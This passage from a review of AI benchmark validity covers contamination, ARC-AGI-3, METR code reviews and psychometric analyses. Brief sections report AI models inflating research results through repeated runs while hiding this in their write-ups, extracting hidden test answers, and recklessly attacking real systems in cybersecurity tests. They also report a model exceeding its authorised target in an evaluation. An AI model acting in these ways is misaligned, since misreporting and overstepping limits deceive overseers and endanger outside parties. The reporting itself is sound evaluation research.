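Output limits could explain some failures but not others. Each response could contain at most 32,000 tokens, and a response that reached the limit counted as wrong. On one grid transformation, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and got nothing right, so most of its responses could have reached the limit. On the column transformation, Qwen3 averaged 13,000 tokens, which means that at most about 41% of its responses reached the limit. About 99% were wrong, so most of these failures must have another cause.

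One possible cause is the length of the decoding. In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the models with public weights, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first. Decoding a cipher also fills the context with pages of working before the mathematics begins, so a model might decode a problem correctly and then solve it less well than usual.

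### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Output limits were also central to a dispute in 2025. In "The Illusion of Thinking", Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that write out long reasoning before answering did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large enough ones. The Apple team took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

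In a reply titled "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", Lawsen blamed the study's design. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so models had to write out at least 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but models were marked as failing when they didn't find a way. Models did well when Lawsen asked for a program that would generate the Hanoi moves.

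The objection about river crossing is decisive for the impossible puzzles, but the one about length explains failures only on the largest towers. Models were already failing at around 10 disks, where a list of moves takes about 10,000 tokens at roughly 10 tokens a move, far below the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking", a follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supports both conclusions. When tested only on solvable river crossings, models handled more than a hundred pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

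A model's success rate on Tower of Hanoi puzzles can also collapse without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time at every puzzle size, with independent errors, and one wrong move spoils the solution. It will then solve 88% of 7-disk puzzles, 36% of 10-disk puzzles and under 2% of 12-disk puzzles. The model would be unreliable for producing the 4,095 moves that a 12-disk puzzle requires, but its failures would be weak evidence that it doesn't understand the rules.

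### Graded changes and questions with no answer

Most of these experiments apply each change at a single strength. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven families of change at five levels of strength to the 100 original problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Six families do not change the correct answer: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. A language model wrote 5,673 altered questions, and 4,473 passed automatic checks, some of which also relied on language models. Golsefid then looked for the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems.

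The four models were already fairly old when the study appeared in August 2026. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed above the threshold at every level of the first five families. GPT-4o-mini fell below it at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and phi4-mini, a small model with public weights, fell below it at the second level of typing errors. A single average would not have shown that these two models had different weaknesses.

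All four models eventually fell below the threshold on conflicting instructions, which range from mild suggestions to commands presented as coming from an administrator. It is unclear whether this shows a lack of understanding. If a prompt contains a problem followed by an order to ignore it, a model that obeys the order may have understood both but given priority to the wrong one.

The seventh family makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to point that out instead of giving a number. Its five levels are different kinds of problem, not increasing strengths. The pen questions in the table illustrate each kind.

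| What is wrong | Illustration | Share of such questions that models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The price of the pens is absent | 92–95% |
| Invented evidence | The price comes from a survey that never took place | 78–90% |
| Not yet knowable | What will twelve pens cost in 2050? | 36–74% |
| Invented entity | The price is in a currency that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| Impossible premise | A shop with 12 pens sells 15 of them | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

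The prompt told models to return a final numerical answer, which might have discouraged them from objecting, but that can't be the whole explanation because they objected to missing information more than nine times in ten under the same prompt. A missing price also makes the calculation impossible, whereas a model can still calculate 12 − 15. The models may be noticing only the faults that prevent the calculation.

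Oddly, phi4-mini, the weakest model on the ordinary problems, did best on impossible premises. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and Golsefid had not checked its marks against human ones, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. But marking errors alone probably don't explain a gap as wide as 95% against 8%, and scores on answerable questions would not have revealed it.

### How researchers look for contamination

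Contamination is one explanation when a model does worse on altered questions. Developers who have the training data can search it for long runs of words that match the test questions. Outsiders often have to use indirect methods, which are much less reliable.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three such methods on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In the first, they searched the web for 513 questions and flagged a question if the results contained its correct answer and at least 30% of its eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. However, a web search can flag questions that aren't in a model's training data and miss questions that are. They also estimated that contamination raises scores by about 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions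 and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

Their second method was to reword 100 questions. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when a description replaced the name of a key person or thing. The descriptions add a step, since the model has to work out who or what is meant. GPT-4o wrote all the new versions, and its own score rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases, so scores may also depend on which model does the rewording.

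The third method hides part of a question and asks the model to restore it. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question, and on average 72.5% of the questions showed what they consider signs of memorisation. They compare the results with random guessing, but a model can beat random guessing on questions it has never seen, because language models learn in training to predict words from context. Some options are also easy to guess: if three of them are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is probably "neither". A better comparison would be the same test on newly written questions that no model could have seen.

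The results for DeepSeek-R1 look especially doubtful. It got 29% of the original questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it never restored a hidden option or word exactly. A fault in how Reddy M and Karmakar collected or read its answers seems more likely than their explanation, which is an unusual form of memorisation.

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for contamination by having copies of a model delete parts of each question, rewrite it and add irrelevant text. The same model then answered from these damaged versions alone. For comparison, it also answered from one careful copy of the question. With eight damaged versions, 10 of the 12 models scored higher than they did with the careful copy. Song and colleagues infer that fragments of the questions had triggered memorized benchmark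 content.

But eight versions can contain more of the question than any one of them, because each leaves out different parts. Reading the same problem in several forms might also help a model that has never seen it. The fairest comparison is between one damaged version and the careful copy. Only 5 of the 12 models did better with the damaged version, and across all the models more answers changed from right to wrong (150) than from wrong to right (112). A comparison with eight careful copies would show how much of the later gain comes from having more text. The test used only 100 questions, so some of the differences between models are likely to be noise.

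### Changing the training data

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training models themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) first searched the published training data of a model called Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, training examples that share the core of a test question but not its wording. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of harder programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, because such filters detect matching text.

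Researchers trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, accuracy on the half left out of training rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the half used for training. The model can't have memorised the left-out questions during this training, so it had learned something general about MuSR problems.

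It is harder to tell how general the gains are. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains extend to other questions on the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. However, guessing would give about 24% accuracy on TrueDetective, so the puzzles may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement.

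In programming, by contrast, training on reworded MBPP tasks raised accuracy on the untouched MBPP tasks by 7 points, and on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, by nearly 12, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies raised the score on the copied tasks by 17 points but didn't help on HumanEval. So contamination can also teach a model skills that carry over to other tasks, and a score raised by contamination may partly reflect those skills.

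Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller dose, with four reworded copies of each question among 10,000 training examples. This raised accuracy on the untouched half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points in three models, compared with training on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training, but the two Qwen models showed no such decline. The researchers estimated the dose from programming data because Olmo 3's training data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR.

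Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, ask a broader question: whether data that resembles a benchmark raises scores without improving wider ability. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch under four conditions, with the same architecture and number of training examples:

- varied data throughout
- the same varied data with a different learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast the weights change
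- a tenth of the first half's data, repeated ten times, then varied data
- a simplified rewrite of the first half's data, in common words and standard forms, then varied data

This design isolates the effect of data well, but it doesn't answer the question. None of the conditions used benchmark questions, and for these four runs Zou and colleagues report statistics about the models' weights but no test scores. One statistic is the share of weight matrices whose values follow a pattern they regard as healthy. At the end of the runs, it was 78.6% with varied data, 81.3% with repetition, 77.2% with simplification and 61.2% with the different learning-rate schedule. The largest difference came from a condition that didn't change the data. Layer-by-layer measurements show more lasting irregularities after simplification, but their effect on ability is unknown.

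Another experiment in the same work gives a reason to doubt that this statistic tracks ability. Removing repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text improved its average score in four of five groups of tests, while the share of healthy matrices fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. Zou and colleagues also compare finished models from different developers. AndesVL-4B scored 96% at reading documents and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 95.3%, but on a visual mathematics benchmark AndesVL got only 27.1% and Qwen3-VL got 51.6%. Such uneven scores would be expected if developers had concentrated on data resembling certain benchmarks, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on the original question, and their results differ between benchmarks.

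### When the score does not drop

The experiments with training data also make good results on altered questions harder to interpret. A rewording test compares a model's performance on familiar and new wording. If training on questions similar to some of those in a benchmark raises scores across the whole benchmark, as it did with MuSR, a model could do equally well on the original and altered questions but much worse on a related benchmark.

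Altered questions can also end up in training data. Kutakh warns that GSM-Symbolic was public before the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 was complete, so the model may have seen both the original and altered versions of a problem. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using templates to generate new numbers just before each test, but a model trained on thousands of problems from the same templates would still have an advantage.

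A test of altered questions can also miss rare failures, just as a test of random addition problems would miss failures on sums with very long carries. Its result applies only to the kinds of change tested. For example, o4-mini handled paraphrases, typing errors and padding almost perfectly, but gave numerical answers to more than nine in ten questions with impossible premises.

The kind of change an evaluator makes to a question matters more than the number of variants. LOOK-UP, the imaginary table of falling distances, would still give the right answer to a reworded question if a program could pick out the time, because every version would lead to the same entry. It would fail if the question asked about 2.5 seconds instead of 2. A model that had learned only the right formula for one kind of problem would still answer correctly when the numbers changed, so detecting its limits takes a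 different kind of problem or a wholly new task. For a similar reason, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report each score alongside a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model already does well above chance.

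## Performance on unfamiliar tasks and in real use

When evaluators alter a known question, they usually keep its format, and a model may have trained on thousands of questions in that format. A new kind of task removes this advantage, at least until developers have time to prepare for it. The ARC-AGI puzzle series is a useful example because its organisers changed the format completely between the second and third versions.

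### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes both versions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, every blue shape might fall until it hits something and then take that thing's colour. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds on the original ARC-AGI.

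ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation published 25 of them, kept 110 private and deliberately made the private games out of distribution relative to the public ones.

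Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person would probably fail some of them.

The scoring also rewards efficiency. For each level a model completes, it gets (h / a)², where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number a fairly good human player took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. The run ends at about five times as many, which would earn 4%. A model can therefore score under 1% even if it finished more than one game in a hundred. Such a score is still very low, since a model that completed every level as slowly as the limit allows would score about 4%. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

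### Scores fall, rankings mostly survive

Paul argues that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring abilities. As evidence, Paul compares scores that fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores also fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, to 77.8% on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the models kept their order. Rankings also changed little on 264,761 paraphrased questions, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, so 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs kept their order.

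Paraphrases only alter known questions, however, so that result is weak evidence about new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 also provided little evidence about how models ranked at launch. The first level of a five-level game counts for a fifteenth of that game's score, and the foundation tests commercial models on 55 games. Completing one more easy first level can thus add up to about 0.12 percentage points to the overall score, and Claude led the second-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.1 points. The 84-point fall from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 also compares two different quantities, because ARC-AGI-2 counts solved puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 squares a ratio of actions.

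### Why scores recovered within months

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the standard scores for the November models in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" and "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Faisal (2026) also reported the perfect score in *ARC Prize 2026*.

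| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which would help with many long tasks besides these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with its reasoning preserved.

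Some of the failures at launch may therefore have happened because the models lost their earlier working, not because they couldn't discover rules. But memory can't explain all of the improvement, because scores on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 79%. Either the models got better at unfamiliar tasks in general, or this task became familiar to them.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the earlier versions of ARC-AGI became familiar to models, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles represented colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stood for. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning. This is good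 evidence that its training data included ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't show how much the material raised its score.

Developers could train on imitations of the 25 public games in the same way. The private games would still have different rules, but a model could learn habits that help with all of them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent with such habits, built from an open model. The agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a few moves, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. But Frieder designed it for this contest, so the score partly reflects human preparation for the format.

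Progress on other games is some evidence of a more general improvement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. People have written a lot about that game, so the models may have used memorized advice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* provides more relevant evidence because it covers learning during the test. It reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

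Both explanations could be partly right. Training on made-up games might teach a model to explore and test guesses in general, much as training on reworded MBPP tasks helped on HumanEval in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's September result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability was. Another new format would help answer that, especially if evaluators used it on models trained before its release.

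### Languages that nobody speaks

Researchers can also invent tasks in which familiar patterns point to the wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this with made-up languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, whose title refers to the view that language models only reuse surface patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described each language in English, gave no example sentences, and collected 50 answers per task from each of GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and two versions of Qwen3, one of which reasoned at length before answering. All of these models were well behind the best ones by 2026.

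One experiment gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary English story, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories. When the prompt presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 57%. So GPT-4o was not simply repeating the pairs because they were in the prompt. However, the measure ignores whether the story means anything, so a model could score high by stringing the pairs together at random.

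Translation is a better test because it has a correct answer. In one pair of invented languages, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future tense in the second, so copying it changes the meaning. All the models came closer to the right translation than random strings did. A harder version used digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

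Qwen3 occasionally produced a perfect translation, which is hard to explain unless it had represented relations such as tense and kinship separately from the words that usually express them. This is good evidence against the view that models use only surface patterns, though Zimmerman and colleagues accept that models may still be using more abstract patterns. GPT-4o was among the best models on the easier translation task but almost completely failed the harder one, so a high score can be a poor guide to performance on a harder task. A score on an ordinary translation benchmark would presumably have been an even poorer guide.

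### Problems with no answer to recall

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics cannot have memorised the solution, because nobody had found one. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers use the same products, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts half of them. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size, although a polynomial number is enough for the determinant.

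Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The models' training data probably included a great deal of related mathematics, and the models may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do. But LOOK-UP would have had no entry for this problem, so the models did more than retrieve stored answers.

A system can solve a hard problem without being able to solve such problems reliably. Suppose it finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, and a checker rejects all the bad ones. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Someone who asks the same system once, with no checker, has only a 1% chance of getting a valid proof. Developers also have more reason to announce successes than failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate from the announcements.

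Solving a very hard problem doesn't show which easier ones a model will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when OpenAI was surprised to find that the model scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody could have inferred this weakness from the proof. Letting the model retain its reasoning fixed part of the problem.

### Inventing a training method

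Some research problems have no equivalent of Lean, and the solver must run experiments to find out whether an idea works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a model after its main training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

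After similar amounts of training time, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. The figure is 35% without matching training time, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If a useless method's results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will appear to improve results by about 1.5 points on average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

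GPT-6 Astra did better, but its higher score could come from better research skills, from knowing the answer, or from both. Its training data was recent enough that it probably included the SDPO paper. The model searched the supplied code for the name and built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but it still didn't fully match SDPO. If a model knows roughly what to do and still falls short, it has trouble carrying out ideas, not just thinking of them. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several bad results.

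The human benchmark is demanding, however. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, and many other people's attempts at a better method presumably failed. Epoch's comparison involves only one invention and doesn't show how a typical human researcher would do with the same budget. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results.

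### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to compare benchmark scores with real use, because project maintainers already decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Automated tests then check whether the model's change solves the problem without breaking existing features.

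METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes (METR, 2026). The changes addressed 95 of the problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they were not told who had written each change. In an earlier study with 18 tasks and one model, METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

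The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would accept its changes on 24.5%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 24.5 / 68, or 36%, which is 24 points below its test pass rate. The average gap in the study was also 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

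The maintainers rejected changes for different reasons, and some are much better evidence of misunderstanding than others. A change suggests that the model misunderstood something if it passes the tests but doesn't fix the problem, or if it breaks other parts of the program. But a model can understand a bug and still write a fix that ignores the project's style rules. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Newer models may also do better.

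Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works. To look for such cases, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one problem. At least in these projects, lenient tests seem to have distorted the scores much more than strict ones.

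A model can also pass by exploiting the test. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating attempts than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Passing this way is evidence of skill at finding weaknesses in tests, but not of the skill the task was meant to measure.

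*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on other kinds of office work. The 11 tasks, which included designing graphics and planning research projects, were marked by the standards Epoch AI expects of its own staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra later took the top two places on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, but they required models to gather context themselves, which most benchmark questions don't.

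### Tests that turned out to be real

People who let a model act for them also need to know whether it will stay within limits. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic examined four of these incidents in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026). It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

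The testers were partly to blame, because they had given the models false information. In a simulation, the model is supposed to attack the target, and a successful attack earns a high score. Two models could score equally well even if one would stop on noticing that the target was real and the other would carry on. D'Amour and colleagues' networks similarly scored alike on the test but behaved differently elsewhere. Evaluators can distinguish the two models only by giving them evidence that the target is real.

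The same difficulty applies to tests of good behaviour. A model may act carefully in a test because it always does so, or because something in that test makes the consequences look real. In the second case, its behaviour in real use depends partly on how often it misjudges the situation. If it mistakes real work for a simulation once in 10,000 tasks, a test of a few hundred tasks would probably miss the problem, but the mistake would happen about 100 times a day across a million daily tasks. The Anthropic incidents show that such mistakes can have real consequences, but not how common they are, because a rate can't be calculated from four cases without the total number of comparable tests.

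Developers can test for this problem more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based partly on an incident involving the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but even 100 independent runs without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or only in situations like the one tested. Evaluators could investigate this by keeping the task the same and varying the evidence about whether the systems are real.

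## Reviews and statistical models of benchmark scores

The experiments described so far give models new questions or tasks. Researchers can also analyze existing scores. Once many models have taken many benchmarks, researchers can use statistics to check whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and whether the pattern matches the abilities the benchmarks were designed to measure.

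### Kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence that a test is valid, and *Measurement to Meaning* applies them to AI. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Content validity is how well a test covers the subject it is meant to measure. Having experts write GPQA's questions helps, but if they neglected ecology, a high score is little evidence that a model knows ecology. Criterion validity is how well scores agree with a trusted standard. Evidence that models' GPQA scores correlate with their scores on real graduate exams would support GPQA's criterion validity. When the standard is a later outcome, psychologists call this predictive validity, for example whether models that do well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems later answer linear algebra questions from a textbook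 correctly. Structural validity is whether the test has the same parts as the ability. If scientific reasoning consists of several skills, GPQA's questions should fall into matching groups, but it is unclear whether they do.

If Olympiad scores reliably predict which model will answer the textbook questions best, they are valid for that purpose, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is.

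### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how often their authors provide evidence of this kind. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and excluded 77.

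Some of the reviewers' questions required judgement. When two reviewers rated the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.
- 17% drew at least some of their questions at random from a defined range of possible questions, and 7% drew all of them that way. Another 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available.
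- 16% used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty when comparing models.
- 53% presented some evidence of construct validity.

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. A 20-point difference on 1,000 questions is real even if nobody runs a significance test, and a benchmark can still predict something useful when the definition of what it measures is contested. The lack of random sampling is more serious because the hold-out guarantee depends on it. But authors who deliberately cover a range of question types, as 55% did at least in part, may cover the subject better than a small random sample would. The review also shows only what authors reported, so a benchmark with a poor paper could still be a good test.

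### Old accuracy predicts new accuracy

The strongest statistical evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones. However, their ranking stayed nearly the same, and a model that was one point better on the old photographs was slightly more than one point better on the new ones. The progress was apparently real, even though researchers had tested models on the same images for years.

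Miller and colleagues extended this result in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) to larger changes, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They plotted each model's accuracy on the old data against its accuracy on the new data, on a suitably stretched scale, and the models often lay close to a straight line. Researchers can also use such a line to predict how much a model's accuracy will drop. If models with 70% and 80% on the old data get 57% and 68% on the new data, a model with 75% will probably get about 62 or 63%. Researchers still have to test a few models on the new data to find the line.

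The pattern doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for some artificial distortions of small images, and for tissue slides from different hospitals. A line fitted to existing models' scores can also mispredict the scores of a model trained in a new way. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, did far better on several altered versions of ImageNet than earlier models' scores predicted.

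A fitted line also can't distinguish between models with nearly equal scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network. It can fit well across models scoring between 60% and 80% and still be useless for choosing between one at 75.9% and another at 76.0%.

### Whether language model benchmarks measure different things

Language models also tend to keep their order on harder successor benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and compared how each one ranked the models. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. A reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark than with another reasoning benchmark, which they call discriminant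 validity. The researchers excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose rankings depended heavily on prompt format.

Benchmarks of abilities mostly passed the first test and failed the second. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues checked this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is

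P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted held-back answers twice, once with one ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, which measures how well a predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Separate abilities improved AUC by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, but by 0.062 when one tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

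A model's score on knowledge benchmarks is a good predictor of its rank on reasoning benchmarks, so a high reasoning score is weaker evidence of reasoning in particular. The correlation doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, because differences in model size could also produce it. The models with public weights ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of all ages because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more words.

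Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, as those with the same stated purpose often ranked models quite differently. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't show which.

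In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers marked by a language model. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect models' skill with a format.

### How the mix of questions affects a score

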